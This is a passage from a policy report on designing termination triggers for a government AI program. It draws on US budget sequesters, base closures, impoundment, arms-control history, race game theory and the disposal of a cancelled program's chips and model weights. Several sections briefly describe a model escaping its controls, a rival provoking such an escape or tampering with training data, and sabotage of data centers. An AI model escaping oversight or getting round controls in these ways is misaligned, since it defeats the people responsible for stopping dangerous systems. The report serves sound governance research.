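Under *Bowsher*, Congress can still take advice from its own auditors and give the binding decision to an executive official. It did this in 1987, when it moved the trigger to the president's budget director, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011). The House had originally wanted the Comptroller General involved because it suspected the budget office of favoring the president. Moving the trigger therefore made it lawful but removed the independence from the president that had helped it pass.

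The drafters had expected a lawsuit and included a fallback procedure that let Congress vote on the cuts itself. Congress used it in July 1986 to reaffirm that year's cuts. An AI law could include a similar clause in case a court struck down the certifier's role.

### Forty years of automatic budget cuts

Congress has used automatic cuts, known as sequesters, to enforce several kinds of budget rules. Pay-as-you-go rules, which appear twice in the table, require Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and of new mandatory spending on programs such as Medicare.

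| Trigger | How often it took effect | What Congress changed or waived |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit limits, 1985–1990 | Three times | Kept one set of cuts in full, reduced one and replaced one; loosened the limits in 1987 and dropped them in 1990 |
| Limits on annual appropriations, 1990–2002 | Twice, both for fiscal 1991 | Canceled one cut; the other saved $1.4 million. Passed special laws to avoid cuts for 2000–2002 |
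| First pay-as-you-go rule, 1990–2002 | Never | Passed laws to prevent cuts, then set the remaining balances to zero |
| 2011 Budget Control Act, annual appropriations | From March 2013 | Changed the limits or their enforcement for every year through 2021 |
| 2011 Budget Control Act, mandatory spending | Every year since 2013 | Extended the cuts ten times; suspended them for Medicare for 23 months |
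| Second pay-as-you-go rule, since 2010 | Never | Exempted all or part of 82 measures and wiped the balances five times |

The deficit limits had some effect. Keith (2004), in *Budget Sequesters*, reports that the three planned cuts totaled $47.8 billion, of which about $16 billion, roughly a third, survived. A budget agreement replaced the largest cut, which could count as a success because one of the law's sponsors said the aim was to force a compromise. But the stock market had crashed the day before that cut began, which probably also made negotiators more willing to agree. In the three years with cuts, the actual deficit exceeded the limit by an average of about $60 billion.

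The law also measured the projected deficit mainly with a single estimate each August. Officials could improve that estimate by delaying payments or selling assets, without changing the government's long-term finances. Managers of an AI program judged on one test date could similarly improve its results for that date without improving the program itself.

The Budget Control Act of 2011 required automatic cuts to save $1.2 trillion over nine years if a committee of Congress could not agree on a better plan. The committee failed, and Congress delayed the first cuts by two months and reduced them by $24 billion. Congress then repeatedly raised the limits on annual appropriations, including by $80 billion for defense and $63 billion for other programs in fiscal 2018, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) describes.

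The cuts to mandatory spending lasted much longer. President Trump ordered the latest round on April 3, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 Mandatory Spending Sequester* (2026). The law exempts about three-quarters of mandatory spending and limits most Medicare cuts to 2 percent. The budget office expects the round to save $38 billion, or about 2.5 percent of the money it covers. Congress has often extended the cuts to offset new spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026). This trigger has probably survived because it is fairly painless and its future savings are useful to legislators. A trigger that halted a large AI program would have neither advantage.

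The second pay-as-you-go rule shows how easily Congress can avoid a trigger. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would lead to $415 billion in cuts in fiscal 2026 unless Congress intervened. In November 2025 Congress set the balances to zero in the law that ended the government shutdown. Congress has usually avoided cuts by writing an exemption into the new law itself. Exemptions and resets removed about $17 trillion from the ten-year tally between 2010 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). Congress could similarly fund a larger AI model and add one sentence exempting it from the termination trigger.

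### Why the base closure commissions worked

Congress bound itself, at least for a few months at a time, when it closed military bases. A 1977 law had made large closures so slow and easy to challenge that they nearly stopped. In 1988 Congress created an independent commission to break the deadlock, and later authorized further rounds of closures in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005.

The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* sets out the steps in a closure round. The Pentagon proposed a list of bases to close or shrink, using published criteria and data that GAO checked. The commission held hearings and could add or remove bases. The president then accepted the whole list or sent it back, and the round ended if he did not forward a list to Congress in time. If he forwarded one, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a joint resolution rejecting the entire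 list within 45 days.

This procedure complied with *Chadha*, and the all-or-nothing vote isolated members whose districts would lose bases. Suppose a list closes bases in 40 House districts. Even if all 40 members vote to reject it, they need 178 more votes for a majority, mostly from members whose own bases are safe. If members could amend the list, each could trade votes to save a local base. Congress never rejected a list, and in 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against doing so.

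The commissions also used their independence to add bases to the Pentagon's list. By the Congressional Research Service's count, they added 35 in 1991, 72 in 1993 and 36 in 1995, but only eight in 2005. The five rounds selected 424 bases or parts of bases for closure or reduction, and reduced the Pentagon's infrastructure by an average of about 5 percent per round.

The financial results are less certain. GAO estimated that the first four rounds had saved a net $16.7 billion by 2001 (Congressional Research Service, *Military Base Closures*). But the five rounds had cost $64.5 billion by 2020, about 50 percent more than the commissions had estimated. The Pentagon reports savings of $12 billion a year, but it lacks complete records to support that estimate, and GAO doubts that it is still valid (Congressional Research Service, *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure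 (BRAC) Process*, 2025).

The Pentagon asked for another round of base closures in each of its budgets for fiscal 2013 through 2018, and Congress refused every time. The 2005 round had made members wary because its initial costs rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, partly because the Pentagon used it to pay for new buildings. GAO also found serious flaws in the Pentagon's estimate of how much space it no longer needed. Local politics probably mattered too. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Defense Secretary Ash Carter said Congress had blocked closures "for obvious reasons". Members who would accept a finished list may still refuse to start a process that could put their own base on it.

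An AI program made up of many laboratories and contracts could use a similar commission to choose which ones to close. The procedure would work less well for a program built around one model, because there would be no majority of legislators whose districts were spared to outvote those whose districts lost out. It would also be too slow for a dangerous model, since the 2005 round of military base closures took about ten years from authorization to completion.

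The timing of the base closure law is easier to copy. Members of Congress agreed to the procedure before they knew which bases would close. Congress could adopt a termination trigger for an AI program before it knows which company's model might set it off, and before any company has much to lose.

### When a president withholds the money

A president can also stop a program against Congress's wishes by refusing to spend the program's money, a practice known as impoundment. President Nixon withheld billions of dollars from programs he opposed. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, and in 1975 the Supreme Court ruled in *Train v. City of New York* that Nixon's administration should have made available the full funding for sewage plants.

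Under the 1974 law, a president who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress and can withhold the money for up to 45 days of a session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, he must release the money. Congress approved about $9 billion in cancellations this way in July 2025, mostly from foreign aid.

A president may also delay spending for limited reasons, such as saving money through greater efficiency. The 1974 law originally let either chamber overrule a delay, but *Chadha* made that veto invalid. An appeals court then ruled in 1987 that the power to delay spending for policy reasons was invalid too, because Congress would not have granted it without the veto. Congress barred such policy delays by law the same year.

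Enforcement is weaker than these rules suggest. GAO has noted that the Comptroller General's duties include suing for the release of withheld money, but after *Bowsher* it is uncertain whether an officer whom Congress can remove may bring such a case. In August 2025 President Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended. Aid groups sued, but in September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding most of the money while the case continued. The Court thought the 1974 law probably barred such groups from suing, so a president who waits until late in the year may be able to cancel funding without a vote in Congress.

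A president could use the same tactic against a national AI program, perhaps to punish a contractor or a state. He could also keep the program running but withhold money from its safety commission. The law could require the commission's approval for new training, so that withholding its money would at least halt that training. It could also fund the commission for several years at a time, so that money withheld in one September would not expire. And it could authorize the president to withhold training money after a certified breach, while requiring him to keep paying the people who guard the weights.

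### A lawful trigger in the United States and elsewhere

Under the two rulings, the main designs for an AI termination trigger compare as follows:

| Design | Lawful? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One chamber votes to stop the program | No, under *Chadha* | |
| The Comptroller General's finding stops it | No, under *Bowsher* | |
| Both chambers pass a resolution to stop it | Yes | The president can veto it |
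| An executive commission's finding stops it | Yes | The president can probably fire the commissioners |
| It stops after a certified breach unless Congress passes a law to continue | Yes | Deadlock could end a safe program |
| The Comptroller General's warning forces a quick vote | Yes | Either chamber can change its own rules and skip the vote |

The strongest lawful design probably combines several of these. An executive commission's finding would halt training, and after any short presidential override expired, only a new law could restart it. If the commission did not act, a warning from the Comptroller General would force a vote. Each year's spending law could also bar funding for training during a halt. A precise threshold would help in court. In *Bowsher*, the lower court rejected a claim that Congress had given away too much power, partly because the law's definitions and standards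 limited officials' discretion.

A parliamentary system would allow some designs that the US Constitution forbids. In Britain, either chamber can already annul many ministerial orders, so Parliament could give one chamber a veto over an AI program's next training run. But a government with a majority would rarely lose such a vote in the House of Commons, as the renewals of the terrorism law showed. It could also repeal the veto quickly.

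Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 shows how little a special voting rule can bind Parliament. The act generally required two-thirds of all members of the Commons, or 434, to approve an early election. On October 28, 2019, a government motion for an early election won only 299 votes. The next day the Commons passed a short bill that set an election date and needed only an ordinary majority.

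A country can make a trigger harder to remove by putting it in the constitution. Germany did this with its limit on government borrowing, which only a two-thirds vote of both chambers can change. In March 2025 both chambers voted to exempt most defense spending, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection had changed many members' minds. Supporters of an AI program would probably make a similar case for removing its trigger by pointing to a foreign rival.

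## Does built-in cancellability weaken a program against foreign rivals?

Competition with a foreign rival is probably the best reason to remove a termination trigger. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a country can gain by giving up its freedom to retreat. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it will fight, and the enemy may then decide not to attack. By this reasoning, a law that makes an AI program easy to stop gives rivals less reason to believe the country will continue it.

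If the program expires in 2029 unless Congress renews it, a rival could keep working until then and try to influence the vote. It could also cause an event that triggers termination, for instance by helping a model escape. Suppliers and staff may also be reluctant to commit. In the earlier data-center example, the company charged about 7 percent more a year under contracts that the government might not renew. A rival with a guaranteed program would avoid that cost.

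In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few months could decide a war. The leaders he imagines weighing a delay for safety also learn that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president, calls for several Manhattan-style programs at once, with long-term loans and guarantees to attract private money. It points out that China already has at least two national institutes openly pursuing AGI. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

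Even Aschenbrenner wants some ability to stop. He hopes for a clear lead partly so that the United States can "spend some of our lead" on safety.

### How an unstoppable program can provoke a rival

Schelling also pointed out that a threat works only if the other side believes that complying will spare it. A rival that expects the American program to continue whatever happens has no reason to hold back its own.

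*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main assumption behind racing, that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this assumption makes racing self-defeating. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's military could also destroy its own makers if they lost control of it. The few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their own country.

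They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (the printed table reverses these two payoffs, but the text makes the order clear). With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

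This conclusion depends on the low value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If that value were 11, each country would race regardless of what the other did, as in the better-known prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also give an example that supports their opponents' case. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build it.

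*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reaches a similar view of a Manhattan Project but expects less from trust. It argues that satellites could easily spot the project's desert compound and that China would not wait for the project to succeed. China could coerce insiders into tampering with training data, attack the cooling systems or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. The paper calls this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also rejects a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and a treaty without verification would be "toothless". In its view, the threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand inspections of the other.

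Critics doubt that sabotage would keep the peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that sabotage could escalate into war and would probably slow AI development without permanently stopping it. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks, only missile strikes would be left. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued that the scheme would need changes to work as deterrence. The same work predicts that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

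A believable way to stop the program might reduce the risk of such an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading country that tries to convince a rival it would not abuse a decisive advantage. In the model, the leading country's gain from abusing that advantage depends partly on the signal it sent earlier. A promise should therefore be more convincing if it is hard to break. A president can easily abandon a promise made in a speech but would need Congress to pass a new law to escape an automatic stop.

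### A two-country game

Suppose a home country announces how its program will work, and a rival then decides whether to stop its own. The payoffs below list the home country first:

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Home country stops | 6, 6 | 0, 4 if the rival is cautious; 0, 9 if it is ambitious |
| Home country continues | 9, 0 | 2, 2 |

A cautious rival fears the technology, so it would rather see both programs stop than win alone. An ambitious rival would rather win. An ambitious rival might also pretend to stop and continue in secret. If inspectors catch it in time, the home country resumes work and both get 2. The three designs then compare as follows:

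| Home country's program | Payoff against a cautious rival | Payoff against an ambitious rival |
|---|---|---|
| Never stops | 2 | 2 |
| Stops on a set date | 6 | 0 |
| Stops if the rival verifiably stops, with a 60% chance of catching a cheat | 6 | 6 |
| Stops if the rival verifiably stops, with a 20% chance of catching a cheat | 6 | 0.4 |

If a program never stops, both cautious and ambitious rivals continue, because continuing gives them a payoff of 2 and stopping gives them 0. A fixed end date works well with a cautious rival, but an ambitious one waits for the date to pass. The reciprocal program does best if inspections are likely to catch cheating. With a 60 percent chance of getting caught, an ambitious rival expects a payoff of only 4.8 from cheating, less than it would get by stopping honestly, so it stops. With a 20 percent chance, it expects 7.6, so it cheats. The break-even chance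 is about 43 percent.

If inspections are as weak as in the last row, the ranking depends on how likely the home country thinks its rival is to be cautious. The program that never stops ranks above the reciprocal one if that probability is below 29 percent, and above the fixed-date one if it is below 33 percent.

The home country's view of the race matters too. If it expects to win safely, it might value a race at more than 6 and prefer never to stop. Or it might think the rival is so far behind that the rival would do worse by racing than by giving up. In that case the rival would quit when faced with an unstoppable program, and the home country would get 9. This is how Schelling's burned bridge is supposed to work, but there is little sign that China would quit. In late 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

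The rival must also believe that the home country will stop, which is doubtful when continuing alone would give the home country a payoff of 9. Even with perfect inspections, the rival should accept a reciprocal offer only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the home country will keep its word. For a fixed date, a cautious rival needs more than an even chance, because it gives up more by stopping if the home country also stops. Congress has a long record of renewing expired programs, which would not reassure the rival.

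The game assumes that both countries are equally strong and leaves out sabotage, which would make the program that never stops less attractive. Roussel and colleagues let the size of the lead vary and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the two countries are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough, both race. If both fear it very much, both pause without an agreement. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause if it trusts the other, or the leader may pause while the country behind tries to overtake it.

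Roussel and colleagues think fear of catastrophe is growing, which would make a mutual pause easier. They rely mostly on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Its president called the proposed American project a "suicide race" (Tegmark 2024, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*).

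### NATO's offer to cancel its missiles

In 1979 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile and accurate nuclear missile that could reach Western Europe. That December, NATO decided to station 108 American Pershing II launchers and 464 cruise missiles in Europe, while also seeking arms control talks to "obviate the need" for them (NATO, *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels*, 1979). The first missiles were due in late 1983, which left about four years to reach a deal.

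In November 1981, President Reagan made the offer specific by proposing to cancel the missiles if the Soviets dismantled their SS-20s and two older types. Moscow called this a propaganda ploy. It would have had to destroy existing weapons in return for the cancellation of American missiles not yet deployed. Large protests in the West may also have led the Soviets to hope that NATO would give up the missiles for nothing. The deployment went ahead on schedule, and the talks stalled.

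The offer also made NATO's position awkward. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* describes a paradox in which governments declared the missiles necessary but lacked the political will to rule out trading them away. If Europe needed the missiles, a successful deal would leave a gap in its defenses. An AI program would have the same problem if its supporters called it essential to national survival while offering to cancel it.

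Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and inspectors checked the work.

Historians disagree about why the Soviets accepted. Sherrett's US Army thesis, *The Dual Track Decision and the INF Treaty*, credits the deployment with letting the United States negotiate from strength. Anderson and Nelson call the treaty a triumph of the deterrence and diplomacy that brought Moscow to the table. Gorbachev gives this view some support in his memoirs, where he wrote that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head". The Pershing II could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes.

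Several chapters of *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) give more weight to changes within the Soviet Union. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton trace the treaty to Soviet war planners, who had realized by the mid-1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would destroy the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. They quote the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who thought Reagan's belligerence had "backfired". Beth Fischer argues that the Kremlin already wanted to end the arms race and that Reagan's missile-defense plan delayed a deal. Gorbachev had refused to reduce nuclear arms unless Reagan limited that plan. He dropped the condition in February 1987, and the two sides then agreed quickly. Ronald Granieri, who is closer to the first group, credits Reagan's consistent wish to abolish nuclear weapons and the politics of 1986 and 1987.

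The American missiles gave Gorbachev a reason to bargain, but they do not explain the timing of the agreement. They had been arriving for more than a year when he took power in March 1985, and the talks had made no progress. The case therefore only partly supports reciprocal offers, because the offer did not stop the program and the Soviet Union accepted it only after deployment had begun and a new leader had taken power.

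In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019. Five years would be much too long to respond to an AI rival that cheated. The treaty also never covered China, whose missiles gave both countries a reason to want out. A deal between two AI powers could similarly fail because of a third.

### Triggers based on danger and on reciprocity

The strong draft has a danger trigger, which applies when a model escapes its controls. It should apply whatever a rival does, because the rival's behavior doesn't make an escaped model any safer. A reciprocal trigger stops the program because the rival has stopped, even if every model has passed its tests. A law should keep the two triggers separate. OpenAI's policy partly combines them in a clause that lets the company relax its requirements when a rival is less careful. A government that copied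 this clause would loosen its danger trigger during a race, when developers have the least time for safety work.

The objection is that a halt could let a less careful rival take the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how soon this would happen. In its main example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader and slows as the gap closes. If the two countries have equal computing power, the follower needs only 4.4 months. The leader would keep its lead through the strong draft's 180-day halt in the first case but lose it in the second.

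Gan also finds that some safety rules could increase global risk if the rival keeps racing. For example, a monthly limit on risk makes the leader's own program safer but slows it mainly near the end, when both countries may have very powerful models. This suggests that a government should pause early and keep each pause as short as the danger allows. It could use a longer halt to try to persuade the rival to stop too, but the danger trigger should remain in force if the rival refuses.

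These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and depend heavily on whether the danger ends once the first country has built its most advanced system. If it does, a two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent in a full-speed race to 7 percent. If the other country's program then continues to the same level, the chance after the pause is still 79 percent.

### Verifying a mutual stop

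Training runs are harder to count than missiles. Satellite images can reveal a large data center, but they can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China declare their computing power, let inspectors count the chips and do all their training in audited facilities.

Inspections can also reveal secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is rare, since proving compliance may require a country to reveal so much that it puts its own security at risk. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training centers separate from military computers, though this would help less if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would examine a facility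 and report only whether it complies, an idea they acknowledge is speculative.

Imperfect inspections can still discourage cheating. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret program in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. However, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding, which may be too high if its success would be disastrous.

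A mutual pause also becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. In the same example, the time it needs to catch the leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Each country then has to pay for more inspections, and after about 19 months the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. If inspections cost half as much, that point comes after nearly 32 months. The AI Futures Project's plan calls for a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or limits on new chips.

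*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that if cheating could quickly bring a decisive advantage, inspections would have to work almost in real time, and there would be very little time to act. A mutual pause should therefore be reviewed well before either side could catch up in secret. If the pause ends before that point, a hidden program cannot overtake the leader while it lasts.

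### Should triggers be public?

A rival has to know about a reciprocal trigger, because a secret offer cannot change what the rival does. The terms should state which work must stop, how inspectors will check that it has stopped, and what happens if they find cheating.

Publishing a danger trigger is riskier, because a rival that knows a single AI system's escape would halt all training has a reason to cause one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage hard to tell from an accident. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants American officials to have options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AI systems that rivals turn against the United States, so both sides may be preparing such attacks.

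The program's managers could easily ignore a secret trigger, and Congress could not check whether they had obeyed it. A halt may be the right response to sabotage, because a model that a rival has tampered with is not safe to keep training. The law could publish the conditions and consequences while keeping the details of tests and alarms secret. During a halt, investigators would look for foreign interference, and the program would have to fix any weakness the rival had used before restarting. A rival could still cause a delay, but it would have to find another weakness to cause a second one.

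## What happens to the computers, model weights and data of a cancelled program?

If a halted program never restarts, the government still has its computers, models, data and staff. Decisions about these can partly undo the cancellation. A data center full of working chips gives its operator, its home state and its former users a reason to ask for the program back. A dangerous model needs guards for as long as a copy exists, even after the program that paid them has ended. A government therefore needs a closing plan, preferably written before anyone wants to close the program.

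### The Superconducting Super Collider

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, the Texas particle accelerator, in October 1993 without such a plan. The federal government had spent about $1.57 billion on it, according to the Department of Energy Inspector General's *Summary Audit Report on Lessons Learned from the Superconducting Super Collider Project* (1996). Texas had invested about $500 million, according to GAO's *Texas's Collider Claim*. Eighteen months before the cancellation, GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) had predicted that funding would become more likely to continue as construction advanced, even if costs rose.

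When the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider became law, there was no firm estimate of what closing it would cost, though Energy Department officials suggested about $1.1 billion over five years. GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) reports that by March 1994 they had cut the figure to $568 million, not counting a settlement with Texas. That included $173 million for subcontracts, $78 million for severance and $25 million for restoring the site. The site estimate had fallen by $85 million in a month, partly because technical advisers thought letting the tunnel flood would be better and cheaper than refilling it.

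The department ended all but two of 1,278 subcontracts within about four months. The other two were cheaper to finish than to settle. One needed another $544,000 of work, but settling it would have cost $632,000.

The leftovers attracted much more interest, and by early March the department had received about 80 ideas for using them. A Texas panel favored a superconductivity center, a cancer treatment facility and a regional computing center built around the project's computers. The department asked Congress for another $180 million, partly for such uses, although it had not chosen any and had no documents to support the figure. GAO advised Congress to wait until it knew what each use would cost.

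The main site went to Ellis County, which stored things like styrofoam cups there for a time, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Investors bought it in 2006 and tried to market it as a data center, but a chemical company took it over in 2012.

### The Artemis hardware

NASA closed or redirected four parts of its Artemis Moon program in early 2026. The combined value of their contracts had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026). The auditors also projected what would have happened if work had continued:

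| System | Early contract value | Value when work stopped | Projected cost and delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stage for a stronger SLS rocket | $962 million | Almost $2 billion | $3.7 billion, November 2028 |
| Adapter for that stage | $131 million | $353 million | $497 million, May 2030 |
| Second launch tower | $383 million | Almost $1.6 billion | $2 billion, December 2026 |
| HALO, a living module for a station in lunar orbit | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | No cost projection, July 2031 |

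Finishing the first three would have added about $2.2 billion to their contracts. The launch tower was probably less than a year from delivery, but NASA needed it only for the stronger rocket, which it no longer planned to build.

In June NASA had not decided how much of the hardware it could reuse. In August it announced that Northrop Grumman would turn HALO into three missions to test power, communications and other equipment on the Moon's surface. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) reported that neither NASA nor the company gave the cost of the conversion. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether NASA is saving money or mainly keeping a contractor at work. HALO's main structure had widespread corrosion, although the new missions may use only its other technology.

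### South Africa's nuclear weapons

When South Africa cancelled its nuclear weapons program, it had to dispose of six bombs and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. Stumpf, who chaired the committee in charge, writes that technicians took the bombs apart between July 1990 and June 1991 while a retired academic audited the process (Stumpf 1995). De Klerk revealed the program in March 1993. By then the government had shredded most of the classified documents and destroyed the sensitive components, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

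South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium from its bombs, each of which had contained an estimated 50 to 60 kilograms, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. Workers melted it into ingots, which stayed in the country under the supervision of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, explains in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that other governments trusted South Africa enough to allow this, whereas Libya later had to give up its nuclear material. South Africa also kept equipment with civilian uses and moved it to other facilities, where inspectors checked how it was used.

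The inspectors first had to establish whether South Africa had declared all its uranium. Former inspectors recall in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the enrichment plant had kept 15 years of operating records, against its own rules. The inspectors used these records and hand calculators to work out how much the plant could have produced, and laboratories in several countries tested samples of the records to confirm their age. Stumpf says these checks took 21 months.

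They also had to confirm that the bombs were gone. South Africa still had numbered parts from each bomb and papers showing where each part belonged, although it had reportedly said it had already destroyed every component, drawing and piece of software (NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023) repeats the claim). Two inspectors spent about four days in a vault matching the parts to the papers. The team then had truckloads of the program's papers burned in the desert, so that nobody could use them to build another bomb. The team's leader, Demetrius Perricos, admitted he could not rule out other copies.

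In September 1993 the IAEA found that the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared was consistent with what the plant could have made. But until its 2010 statement, the IAEA did not list South Africa among the countries with no sign of undeclared nuclear material, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

Kelley's first lesson is that a government should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analyzed it. Inspectors in South Africa succeeded partly because some of the evidence survived and the government gave them nearly free access. A government that secretly wanted to keep a weapon, or a model, would be much harder to check.

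### A closing plan for an AI program

A closing plan should give each asset a new owner or guard, a deadline and the money to meet it. The right choices depend on why the program ended:

| Asset | If the program was wasteful | If a model was dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Sell or reassign them quickly | Wipe them and limit how the next owner uses them |
| Model weights | Transfer or publish them | Seal them for investigators, then usually delete them |
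| Training data | Return borrowed data and share the rest | Also lock up data that taught the model dangerous skills |
| Research methods | Index and publish them | Restrict the methods that would help someone rebuild the model |
| Services | Move users over several months | Stop at once and use a backup |

The plan has to start with a list of what the government owns and where it is. NASA has given Artemis contractors more than $26 billion in government property, and auditors found two cases in which a contractor misused some of it (NASA Office of Inspector General, *Inspector General Examines Management of $26 Billion in Government Property*). In the 1990s, auditors found that the Energy Department, which now runs the Genesis Mission, could not account for some surplus computers (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Dept. Missing Millions in Equipment, Auditors Report*). More recently, the department's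 Brookhaven laboratory failed to identify which of its computing equipment was sensitive (FedScoop, *National lab's mismanagement of property put sensitive information and tech at risk*).

### Data centers and chips

AI chips lose value quickly because better ones keep arriving. Suppose the government closes a data center whose chips would sell for $2 billion that day. Their price falls by 40 percent a year, and guarding and maintaining them while they are idle costs $100 million a year:

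| Delay before sale | Sale price | Cost of keeping the chips | Net proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
| 6 months | $1.55 billion | $0.05 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 1 year | $1.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2 years | $0.72 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.52 billion |
| 3 years | $0.43 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.13 billion |

Taking a year to decide what to do with the chips would cost $900 million. If demand were strong and prices fell by only 20 percent a year, the delay would still cost $500 million. After the Super Collider was cancelled, Congress gave the Energy Department eight months just to recommend new uses.

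Selling immediately brings in the most money, but the buyers would most likely be AI companies. If the government cancelled the program because its work was dangerous, the sale might help one of them attempt the same work. The government could ban certain uses as a condition of sale, but buyers would then pay less and someone would have to check that they complied.

Handing the computers to public research keeps them useful but costs money. If running the center costs $300 million a year, three years would cost $900 million, and the chips would lose about $1.57 billion in value in that time. The research would have to be worth more than about $820 million a year to be a better choice than selling the computers immediately. It might well be, particularly if universities would otherwise rent similar computers at market prices.

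In the United States, universities with National Science Foundation grants can already receive surplus federal equipment if they use it for research or education, under a program described by the NSF Office of Inspector General. Transfers of computers from a dangerous program would need stricter terms, such as a limit on the size of the models the university could train.

Idle chips lose value without producing anything, and they make the program easy to restart. Keeping them idle makes sense mainly during a short investigation, and even then the government could do other work on the computers that are not evidence. Leaving all the computers idle for the strong draft's 180-day halt would cost about $500 million in this example.

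Disposal rules can cause further delay. The Department of Energy normally has to offer surplus equipment to other agencies for a set period before selling it. The department's auditors found that its Livermore laboratory had sold some items before that period ended, so other agencies lost their chance to claim them. A law closing an AI program could keep the offer period but shorten it for chips. If the program had rented its computers, the government would have no chips to sell, but it would still need proof that the cloud company had erased the program's files.

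### Model weights

A cancelled program can show that it has erased a particular copy of its model weights, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists. The IAEA could check South Africa's uranium because the amount that went into the enrichment plant had to equal the products, waste and losses. Copying weights uses nothing up, so inspectors have no similar total to check. Even a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

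Biological weapons might be a closer comparison, because someone can grow a large supply from a small sample. South Africa had a biological program too, but no international body verified its closure, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*.

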